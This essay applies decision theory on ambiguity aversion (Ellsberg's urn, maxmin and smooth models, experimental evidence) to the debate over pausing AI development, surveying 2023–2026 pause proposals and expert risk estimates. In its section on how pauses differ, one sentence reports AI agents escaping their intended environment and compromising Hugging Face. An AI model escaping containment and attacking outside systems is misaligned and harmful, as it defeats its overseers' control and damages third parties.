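# Ambiguity aversion and status quo bias in the choice between pausing and continuing AI development

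## The choice between pausing and continuing

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over comparable options with unknown ones. Status quo bias is a tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. Economists and psychologists have studied both mainly through bets and through decisions on issues such as vaccination and climate policy. Both are also relevant to the public debate over whether to pause or continue developing more capable AI systems. Nobody knows the probability that continuing would end in disaster, and people disagree about which option is the status quo.

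A pause is a deliberate halt to, or limit on, the training of more capable AI systems, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model. Continuing means letting developers train more capable systems at roughly the pace they choose. This definition of a pause is broader than ordinary usage because it includes even mild limits on the pace of training. Some people who want such limits say firmly that they do not want a pause.

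### Proposals from 2023 to 2026

The first proposal for a pause to draw wide attention was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to let outsiders verify that they had stopped. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market.

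In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. More than 71,000 people have signed. According to the institute, they include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, from opposite ends of American politics, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

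The next letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came from inside the industry and asked for much less. In it, published that July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing down. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was a large part of why so many could sign, since a person can want the ability to slow down without believing it is time to use it. In economic terms, the signatories wanted option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

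"Pacing" is also a loose word. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that it could cover many different policies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), where he outlined five principles for legislation. One was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei's target is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better models, which then help to build even better ones.

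### How pauses differ

A single company can pause on its own. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait and has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026). Such pauses tend to be short because a company that stops alone falls behind the others. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the heads of the American labs were coming to agree that a slowdown might be necessary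 and that none of them could risk going first.

A national law removes that problem among domestic companies but not between countries. How much this matters depends on how long a pause has to last. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, Eli Lifland argues that making the danger very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland and his colleagues would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the intention is serious, and then try very hard to reach an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race.

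Pauses also differ in how they end. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have lasted at least six months. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The 2025 statement sets conditions instead of a date. Anthropic's delay lasts until January, or longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. None of these proposals is for a permanent halt, but a ban whose conditions nobody can meet would be permanent in effect. This worries even some people who want a way to pause AI development. One OpenAI employee, explaining their decision to sign the July letter in a statement reprinted by Mowshowitz, promised to fight any pause that lasted forever.

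The scope of a pause can matter more than its length. Lifland's group used its own model of AI progress to compare Anthropic's measures with the longer wait that Amodei wants in law, looking at when AI would fully automate AI research and, later, nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
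| 60-to-90-day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week postponement of pretraining, which sounds like the larger sacrifice, delayed dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only two or three days, because the rest of the research continued. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, from forecasters who favour a much longer pause, and Lifland thinks the figure for pretraining is a little too low. The ranking is easier to believe than the numbers, because postponing one training run lets researchers keep improving their methods with the best model they have, while a waiting period temporarily takes that model away from them. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes, though, that Anthropic's safety and security staff may use a new model during the 14 days.

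### The case for continuing

Amodei is also among the clearest advocates of continuing. In Part 2, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also gave a personal reason for hurrying, which was that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delay can harm people in that position. The Institute for Progress likewise lists growth and new cures among the things to consider before slowing AI down, though it too takes the dangers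 of automated AI research seriously.

Amodei also used to object that nobody had a good use for the time a pause would provide. The models of 2023 were too weak to seriously deceive people or carry out serious cyberattacks, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers about those dangers, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This change of mind is why he wants developers to slow down, though he still rejects a halt.

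Others reject even the slowdown. According to Parekh, when Amodei first called for one in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies agreed within hours, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented and officials in Washington called the matter a hoax. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece published by Mindplex, objected more generally to the 2025 statement, calling the ban potentially dangerous and, as an attempt to halt technological progress, futile.

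These arguments are about different things. The promise of cures and growth concerns how good the good outcome would be, while confidence that developers can build AI safely concerns how likely the bad outcome is. The worry about authoritarian states concerns whether a pause would hold and what the world would look like if it did not. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others, so it helps to have a way of combining them.

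### Expected utility, risk and ambiguity

The standard way to choose between pausing and continuing is to compare their expected utilities. A decision-maker gives each possible outcome of each option a utility, which is a number for how good the outcome is, and multiplies it by the probability of that outcome under that option. The sum of these products is the option's expected utility, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the higher total.

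Take an invented example, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. Continuing ends in one of two ways: it goes well, which is worth 100, or it ends in catastrophe, which is worth 0. A pause that holds keeps the present, which is worth 60. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the expected utility of continuing is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90.

That beats 60, so continuing wins.

The comparison depends heavily on giving the present a utility of 60. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, continuing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which equals 60 when *p* is 40%. So someone who rates the present at 60 would accept up to a 40% chance of catastrophe for a chance at the good outcome. Many people would find that appalling, and they would need to rate the present higher. At 95, a 10% chance of catastrophe is already too much. People who agree on the odds can therefore still disagree about whether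 to pause.

The example is also simpler than any real proposal. A pause that rival developers ignore might be worth less than 60, and most advocates of a pause want it to make later development safer. If the pause cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, pausing first and continuing afterwards would be worth 98, minus any value lost to the delay, and could be better than continuing immediately.

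Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as with a fair die, and of ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown or in dispute. (AI developers use "risk" more loosely, for any danger.) A figure such as 10% for the chance of an AI catastrophe is ambiguous in this sense. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no earlier superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter observed that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Experts also disagree about the probability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by Mowshowitz, says some put the chance that AI destroys civilization at 2 to 20% and others above 90%.

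Amodei thinks it is a mistake to picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the probability depends on how carefully people build the systems and how well governments oversee them. That is surely right, but it does not turn ambiguity into risk. The chances of catastrophe under careful and careless development could in principle be known, but both are in dispute. To get a single figure for continuing, one would also have to predict how carefully a handful of competing companies and governments will behave.

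The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines a car travelling at 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The driver does not know where the edge is and so cannot work out the chance of going over it. Häggström advises stopping the car, and he compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing down to 85 km/h.

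Expected utility alone does not support that advice. Suppose a decision maker finds both 10% and 50% reasonable as the chance of catastrophe. Continuing is then worth 90 on the first figure and 50 on the second, while pausing is worth 60, so the better choice depends on which figure she uses. If she gives the two figures equal weight, she has a single probability again, 30%, and continuing wins by 70 to 60. If she thinks she has no grounds for those weights either, she needs another rule.

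## Ambiguity aversion: definition, models and evidence

Decision theorists have proposed several such rules, and they usually test them on an urn of coloured balls from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Ellsberg attributed ambiguity to information too scarce, unreliable or conflicting to give a person much confidence in any one estimate of the odds. He expected people to find ambiguity in the results of research and development and in the performance of a new president.

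### Ellsberg's urn

The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before one ball is drawn at random, the player chooses between a bet that pays $100 if the ball is red and one that pays $100 if it is black. She then makes a separate choice between a bet that pays $100 on red or yellow and one that pays $100 on black or yellow.

Most people choose red over black, and then black-or-yellow over red-or-yellow. Each choice looks sensible by itself. Red has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, while black's chance could be anywhere from zero to two in three. Black-or-yellow has exactly a two-in-three chance, while the chance for red-or-yellow could be as low as one in three.

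No probabilities make both choices consistent with maximising expected utility. If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, the expected utility of a bet is its probability of winning. Preferring red to black therefore means that *r* > *b*, where *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of red, black and yellow. Preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow means that *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*. Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *b* > *r*, which contradicts the first inequality.

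The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage derived expected utility. According to this principle, an outcome that is the same under both options should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball loses under both of the first two bets and wins under both of the others. Apart from that, the player faces the same choice twice, between winning on red and winning on black, but she chooses differently the second time.

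Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting such questions to colleagues under conditions he called "absolutely nonexperimental". Paul Samuelson followed the axioms, or said he would. Howard Raiffa violated them and felt guilty about it, and Savage himself violated them when Ellsberg last tested him. The preference also did more than break ties, since many people would still rather bet on red than on yellow if one red ball were removed from the urn.

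### What ambiguity aversion is not

Risk aversion cannot explain these choices. A risk-averse person prefers a sure $50 to a coin toss for $100 because the second $50 adds less utility than the first. But each bet on the urn pays either $100 or nothing, so everyone who likes money wants the highest probability of winning, however risk-averse they are. The contradiction between *r* > *b* and *b* > *r* therefore remains.

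Evidence conflicts on whether ambiguity aversion and risk aversion go together in the same people. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015) measured both in the same participants and found no significant correlation. *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) found that, in a large Dutch sample, the most ambiguity-averse group was also the most risk-averse, other things being equal.

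Pessimism does not explain the choices either, at least in the ordinary sense of thinking that bad outcomes are likely. If the player suspects that the urn holds only 20 black balls, she will bet on red rather than black. But that leaves 40 yellow balls, so red-or-yellow wins on 70 balls and black-or-yellow on only 60, and she should choose red-or-yellow. To make both of the usual choices out of pessimism, she would have to change her belief about the urn with each bet, thinking black scarce when she bets on black and yellow scarce when she bets on red or yellow.

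Ellsberg called the attitude conservatism instead. A conservative player has a best estimate but doesn't trust it much, so she acts as though the worst were somewhat more likely than she thinks it is, even though she doesn't expect it. Similarly, someone could estimate a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe and still be unwilling to rely heavily on that estimate.

Suspicion of the experimenter is harder to dismiss, because a participant may reasonably wonder who filled the urn and why. Later experimenters have tried to remove this worry by letting participants choose the winning colour.

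### Maxmin expected utility

The most widely used model of ambiguity aversion comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that they published in a journal three years later. They keep the utilities of the standard theory but replace its single probability assignment with a set of priors, which contains every probability assignment the decision maker regards as reasonable. Call the set *C*, and write EU(*f*, *p*) for the expected utility of option *f* when the probabilities are *p*. The value of the option is

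*V*(*f*) = the minimum of EU(*f*, *p*) over all *p* in *C*.

The decision maker calculates each option's expected utility under each prior, then chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest.

In the urn, her priors run from "no black balls" to "60 black balls", always with 30 red.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
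| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Maxmin ranks the bets using only the column of lowest chances. It ranks red above black (1/3 versus 0) and black-or-yellow above red-or-yellow (2/3 versus 1/3), which matches the choices people usually make.

Maxmin ranks options by their worst expected utility across the set of priors, not by their worst outcome. As Ellsberg pointed out, all four bets pay $0 at worst and $100 at best, so somebody who looked only at the payoffs would be indifferent among them. How cautious maxmin is depends on the set of priors. It is ordinary expected utility when the set contains a single prior, and it amounts to comparing worst outcomes when the set contains every conceivable prior.

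Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved which preferences the formula describes. Most of their axioms are standard, but two are not. One weakens Savage's approach by requiring that a preference between two options hold when both are mixed with the same constant option, but allowing it to change when they are mixed with other options. The other, uncertainty aversion, holds that if a person is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Mixing can help because it can hedge away the ambiguity. In the urn example, a player who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on yellow has exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, whatever the urn contains.

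Maxmin is an extreme rule because a single pessimistic prior can determine the choice. Ellsberg thought that using it alone would discard evidence. He suggested a weighted average of the expected utility on the player's best estimate and the lowest expected utility she finds reasonable, with more weight on the best estimate the more confident she is in it. If her best estimate is that black and yellow are equally common and she gives it a weight of one quarter, a bet on black is worth 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/12. If a few sample draws raise that weight to three quarters, the bet is worth 1/4, close to the 1/3 for red. The rule thus has the desirable property that her aversion fades as she learns.

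### Alpha-maxmin and the smooth model

Alpha-maxmin makes room for hope as well as caution. It averages the lowest and highest expected utilities, with a weight *α* between 0 and 1 on the lowest:

*V*(*f*) = *α* × (minimum of EU(*f*, *p*)) + (1 − *α*) × (maximum of EU(*f*, *p*)), over all *p* in *C*.

At *α* = 1 this is maxmin. In the urn, black is worth (1 − *α*) × 2/3 and red is worth 1/3, so a player prefers red when *α* is above one half. Red-or-yellow is worth 1 − 2*α*/3 and black-or-yellow is worth 2/3, so she prefers black-or-yellow under the same condition. She therefore makes the usual choices when *α* is above one half, makes the opposite choices when it is below, and is indifferent when it is exactly one half. Ellsberg found a minority who preferred the unknown odds.

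Both of these rules look only at the ends of the range. A prior in the middle counts for nothing, even if the decision maker finds it by far the most plausible. In the smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, every prior counts. The decision maker gives each prior *p* a weight *μ*(*p*), which is her probability that *p* is the right one, and she passes each expected utility through a function *φ* before averaging:

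*V*(*f*) = the sum of *μ*(*p*) × *φ*(EU(*f*, *p*)) over all *p* she considers.

If *φ* is linear, the priors average into a single probability distribution and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. A concave *φ*, which rises more and more slowly, represents ambiguity aversion, because an expected utility below average under one prior lowers an option's value more than one equally far above average under another prior raises it.

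Suppose the player thinks the 60 unknown balls are either all black or all yellow, with equal probability, and let *φ* be the square root. Red is worth √(1/3), about 0.58. Black is worth half of √0 plus half of √(2/3), about 0.41. Red-or-yellow is worth about 0.79 and black-or-yellow about 0.82. She makes the usual choices, though the second one is close.

Klibanoff and colleagues give the example of a manager whose experts report different probabilities that a venture will succeed. The weights *μ* express how much the manager trusts each expert. Klibanoff and colleagues argue that a 20% guess that a particular expert is right is softer information than a 20% chance in a lottery, and that a person may reasonably treat it with more caution. Experts similarly report different probabilities of AI catastrophe.

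The smooth model also separates the decision maker's information from her attitude to ambiguity. The priors and their weights describe her information, and the shape of *φ* describes her attitude. In maxmin, a wide set of priors may mean that she knows little or that she is very cautious about what she does know, and the formula gives no way to tell which. As *φ* becomes more sharply curved, the smooth model approaches maxmin.

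In the smooth model, ambiguity-averse people have a different utility function for unknown odds than for known ones. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2013) measured both functions in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* and did not find a difference. This is a problem for predicting behaviour with the model, but it matters less for using the model to decide what to do.

All of these models rank every pair of options, unlike Truman Bewley's, in which a person prefers one option to another only if it is better under every prior.

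### Where the effect fails

Economists often assume that people dislike ambiguity in all situations. Kocher and colleagues tested that assumption on 501 participants, who could bet on a bag with known odds or on an opaque bag holding 100 chips in an unknown mix of colours. Participants chose their winning colour before they knew what it was for, so nobody could have rigged the bag against them. Each participant faced only one type of bet. The chance of drawing the chosen colour was in effect 50% with two colours and 10% with ten. Some participants stood to win €20, and others to lose €20 from money they had received at the start.

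The table gives the share of participants who chose the unknown bag. The last column excludes the many whose later choices were consistent with treating known and unknown odds alike.

| Bet | All participants | Those distinct from neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 39% | 15% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 48% | 65% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 58% | 71% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63% | 28% |

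The group as a whole was ambiguity averse only for the bet most like Ellsberg's, and only mildly. The median participant treated the unknown bag as equal to a 48% chance of winning, while a neutral person would treat it as 50%. Participants who were not neutral showed a fourfold pattern: they avoided ambiguity for likely gains and unlikely losses, and sought it for unlikely gains and likely losses. However, this last column is based on only 17 to 26 people per row, and its result for unlikely losses is the opposite of the whole group's.

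Calling ambiguity aversion "the exception" slightly overstates this evidence. Between 63% and 78% of participants in these four groups counted as neutral, but the test could not distinguish neutral people from slightly averse ones. The published version has a safer title, *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018).

Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same fourfold pattern in two experiments that used movements in stock indices instead of bags and chips. A likely reason for the pattern is ambiguity-induced insensitivity, which *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* describes as a tendency to treat uncertain events as if they were close to fifty-fifty. If a 10% chance feels more like 30%, an unknown chance of winning looks attractive and an unknown chance of losing looks frightening.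 Likely events feel less likely than they are, so an unknown chance of winning looks less attractive and an unknown chance of losing less frightening.

Plain maxmin cannot produce this pattern. If a player's priors include every possible mix of chips, she treats the unknown bag as certain not to win in the gain cases and certain to lose in the loss cases, so she avoids it in all four. Alpha-maxmin can reproduce the whole pattern with two values of *α*, though needing a different one for losses makes the fit less impressive. With *α* at 0.6 for gains, she treats the bag as a 40% chance of winning, which is worse than a known 50% but better than a known 10%. With *α* at 0.4 for losses, she treats it as a 40% chance of losing, which is better than a known 50% but worse than a known 10%.

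Measured ambiguity aversion also depends on how experimenters ask the question. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used a version of Ellsberg's urn with ten red balls and twenty black or white ones, and found that ambiguity aversion was only a secondary phenomenon. Another influence is comparative ignorance, in which people feel their ignorance of the odds most when they can compare them with better-known odds. The usual reference for this is Craig Fox and Amos Tversky's work from 1995.

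How people respond to ambiguity also depends on their knowledge of the subject. Ellsberg imagined an American who knew nothing about cricket. He expected that person to roughly follow Savage's axioms when betting on the coin toss that decides which side bats first, but perhaps not when betting on which side would win the match. Psychologists use the term "competence effect" for people's preference for bets on subjects they feel they understand. If the effect carries over to AI, engineers and the public could react differently to the same disputed odds, though none of these experiments tested that.

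### Variation across people and countries

*Off the Charts* (l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest international comparison, which ran the same experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. A transparent urn held eight balls numbered 1 to 8. An opaque urn also held eight numbered balls, but some numbers could be missing and others repeated. For each urn, the students stated the sure amount of money they valued as much as a bet on it. The difference between the two amounts measured how much they would pay to avoid ambiguity.

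Students in every country were, on average, ambiguity averse for gains. Belgian students, for example, would give up about 10 percentage points of their chance of winning to bet on known odds. Their aversion was much weaker for losses. In Peru, Tunisia and the United Kingdom, the results were consistent with students being neutral on average, and in Nigeria students preferred ambiguity.

L'Haridon and colleagues found less ambiguity seeking than most earlier studies, even for unlikely gains. They suspect this is because their students priced the two urns in separate parts of the experiment and never had to choose directly between them. If so, their figures are a lower bound on how strongly people react when they see known and unknown odds together. The stakes were also fairly small, and related work had found ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains only after the experimenters doubled the stakes.

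Choices vary a great deal within countries. The best model l'Haridon's group built from the students' characteristics explained just 3% of the differences between individuals. Most of the variation from one choice to the next looked like noise, since the type of bet explained only about 19% of it for gains and 10% for losses. For bets with known odds, a similar model explained about three quarters of that variation. People seem to handle unknown odds much less consistently than known ones.

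Von Gaudecker and colleagues found clearer patterns by following 2,177 Dutch adults through up to six survey waves between November 2018 and May 2021. Participants chose between a lottery with known odds and a €20 prize that depended on the Amsterdam stock index. The researchers adjusted the lottery to find roughly the odds at which each person was indifferent between the two, called the matching probability of the stock index outcome.

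For an ambiguity-neutral person, the matching probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. In this sample they added up to between 88% and 98%, a sign of mild ambiguity aversion. Insensitivity was larger. The average matching probability was 36% for the index gaining more than 10% in six months and also 36% for it losing more than 5%, which add up to 72%. But for a bet that paid if either happened, the average was only 42%.

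Each person's attitudes were largely stable over the two and a half years, once the researchers allowed for errors in individual choices. Ambiguity aversion also carried over to bets on how warm the next Dutch winter would be, although insensitivity carried over less well. The researchers sorted people into four types, each with 20 to 30% of the sample. One type was close to neutral, another was averse to ambiguity, a third somewhat liked it, and the fourth chose too erratically to show a clear attitude. So a typical group of decision makers includes some people who dislike ambiguity, some who like it, and quite a few with no clear preference.

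These attitudes predict some behaviour outside the experiment. The averse type held the least risky investments, even after the researchers accounted for wealth and risk aversion. But Trautmann and van de Kuilen's survey *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015) found mixed results on whether such measurements predict behaviour outside the laboratory, so a person's choice of urn may not reveal their view on AI policy.

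### Is ambiguity aversion rational?

Savage's defenders say that the cautious player is counting the same danger twice. Her best estimate of the odds already includes the chance that black balls are scarce, weighted by her evidence, so she should not give the bad cases extra weight. Ellsberg raised this objection himself and had the player reply that she knew her estimate rested on little evidence. She would act on it if she were betting pennies, but when the stakes are important, she also considers how badly she might do if it is wrong. She is willing to accept a slightly lower expected payoff, by her best estimate, for protection against that outcome. Ellsberg saw no obvious reason to think she would do worse in the long run.

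The critics have a better argument that uses a coin toss. If the player may bet on either black or yellow, she can toss a coin to choose between them and have exactly a one-in-three chance of winning, the same as with red. She then has no reason to pay extra to bet on red. This works only because the urn offers two mirror-image bets and she is free to pick either. Ellsberg deliberately did not give people that freedom in his questions, and it is rare outside games. Someone who fears a catastrophe usually has no equal and opposite bet available.

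The most serious objection concerns new information. Suppose a maxmin player is about to choose between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow. Someone has drawn the ball, and an assistant offers to tell her for free whether it is yellow. Without that information, she bets on black or yellow, which is worth 2/3 to her.

Now suppose she accepts the hint. If the ball is yellow, both bets win and her choice doesn't matter. If it is not yellow, she revises each of her priors. With *b* black balls in the urn, the chance that the ball is red is 30/(30 + *b*), which lies between 1/3 and 1. The chance that it is black is *b*/(30 + *b*), which lies between 0 and 2/3. Her worst case is now better with red, so she switches to red-or-yellow. Whatever the assistant tells her, she no longer has a reason to prefer the bet she preferred before the hint.

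This is dynamic inconsistency, because she makes a plan knowing that she will want to break it. It also leads her to refuse free information. If she hears the hint, she will end up with red-or-yellow, which is worth only 1/3 to her beforehand. If her utility rises in proportion to money, she would pay up to $33 not to hear it. Someone who maximises expected utility never pays to avoid information that she alone will act on, because she can ignore a useless hint. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such difficulties are fundamental to ambiguity aversion and not a defect of one particular formula.

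One reply from defenders is that a person who can foresee her own change of mind can plan around it, by placing her bet before the assistant speaks or by resolving to stick to her intended bet afterwards. Refusing the hint is then no stranger than other ways of preventing herself from making a later choice that she now thinks worse. This is a fair answer for someone who can commit herself, but governments and companies often cannot, and a committee whose membership changes may not want to.

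Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that maxmin becomes consistent over time if the set of priors has a "rectangular" structure that fits the order in which information will arrive. Roughly, the set must combine every reasonable probability for each piece of news with every reasonable belief that could follow it. A decision maker with such a set has no reason to abandon her plan as the news arrives.

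The urn shows the drawback of this repair. The chance of yellow could be as high as 2/3, and the chance of red, if the ball isn't yellow, could be as low as 1/3. A rectangular set has to combine the two, so it includes a prior that gives red a probability of 1/9, even though the player knows that a third of the balls are red. The set also includes a prior that gives red a probability of 1, so the worst case for black-or-yellow falls to 0, while the worst case for red-or-yellow stays at 1/3. She now prefers red-or-yellow from the start, which makes her consistent but is no longer the choice that the model was meant to explain. The repair also works only for one fixed order of information, so a change in what she will learn, or when, requires a new set of priors.

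Evidence about who is ambiguity averse does not settle whether the attitude is simply a mistake. If it were, one might expect more of it among people who reason badly. As that would predict, the nearly neutral type in the Dutch study was the best educated and the most numerate. But among the students l'Haridon and colleagues tested, those with higher grades were more averse to ambiguity over losses.

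Critics have shown that maxmin can give bad advice when a decision comes in stages. The alternative has its own problem, because a player who insists on a single probability for black has to make one up and then act as though she knew it. For a single choice with nothing more to learn, the critics' objection seems a poor reason to call the cautious player irrational. A pause is different, since much of the case for it is that people would use the time to learn more. Anyone who defends a pause by appeal to the worst reasonable prior should be able to say beforehand which findings would lead them to resume, and whether they would still want to resume once those findings came in.

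## Whether ambiguity aversion favours a pause

A defender of a pause can argue from ambiguity in four steps:

1. Nobody knows the chance that continuing would end in catastrophe.
2. People know the odds under a pause better.
3. Between comparable options, one should avoid the one with unknown odds.
4. So developers should pause.

The argument is modelled on Ellsberg's urn, with pausing as the bet on red and continuing as the bet on black. Part of its appeal is that people can accept it without first settling how dangerous AI is. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could still favour a pause if they admit how unsure they are.

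The urn is a simpler case, though, because red and black both pay $100 and the bets differ only in their odds. Continuing AI development would bring more benefit than a pause if it goes well, so anyone arguing that ambiguity aversion favours a pause has to show that the unknown odds outweigh this larger potential benefit. Whether they do depends partly on how wide the range of reasonable odds is.

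### How far the estimates differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives some of the newest figures. In May and June 2026, the institute asked AI experts how likely it was that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. It asked the question under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

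| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

AI researchers disagree widely about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and a median hides this disagreement. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that in a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range was 0% to 100%.

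Well-known individuals differ almost as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% and Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that in September 2026 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three more estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put it above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years.

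Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. Williams assumed that there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Irving named no period. A catastrophe as the institute defined it could leave almost 90% of humanity alive, while a permanent loss of human power might kill nobody. But people also disagree when they answer the same question. Among 22 forecasters and specialists who examined their disagreement together, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

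People's estimates also depend heavily on how the question is asked, which suggests that they hardly have a definite probability in mind. When researchers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for it as one chance in some number, the median was about 750,000 times smaller.

Anyone who consults a chatbot may get a false impression of agreement. Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 AI models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. As Kauk points out, these answers are unlikely to be independent, because the models probably reproduce their training data, which includes the published surveys. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources appeared in 18% of the models' explanations.

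The claim that nobody knows the odds of continuing is therefore well supported. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about the likely outcomes once AI systems start designing better ones. If so, more surveys will not narrow the range much, because experts have no agreed way to work out an answer.

### Experts who disagree and experts who are vague

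In most experiments on ambiguity, participants see an urn or a vague range of odds. A government considering a pause instead faces many experts who contradict one another, often with fairly definite numbers. Psychologists have found that people treat the two situations differently.

Three studies in Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) compared two equally believable sources who gave conflicting messages with two who agreed on a vague one. The messages were equally informative, but people generally preferred the vague sources and thought the conflicting ones less credible. Gajdos and Vergnaud's *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information* reports that a later experiment with professional actuaries confirmed this aversion using numerical probabilities. People also tend to make more pessimistic best estimates when sources conflict, possibly because they feel they must side with one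 source and pick the more cautious.

This suggests that open disagreement among experts should make the public warier of AI than an agreed statement of uncertainty would. But Smithson found that when the outcome was bad, people were almost evenly split between conflicting and vague sources. The finding for good outcomes may therefore not apply to an AI catastrophe.

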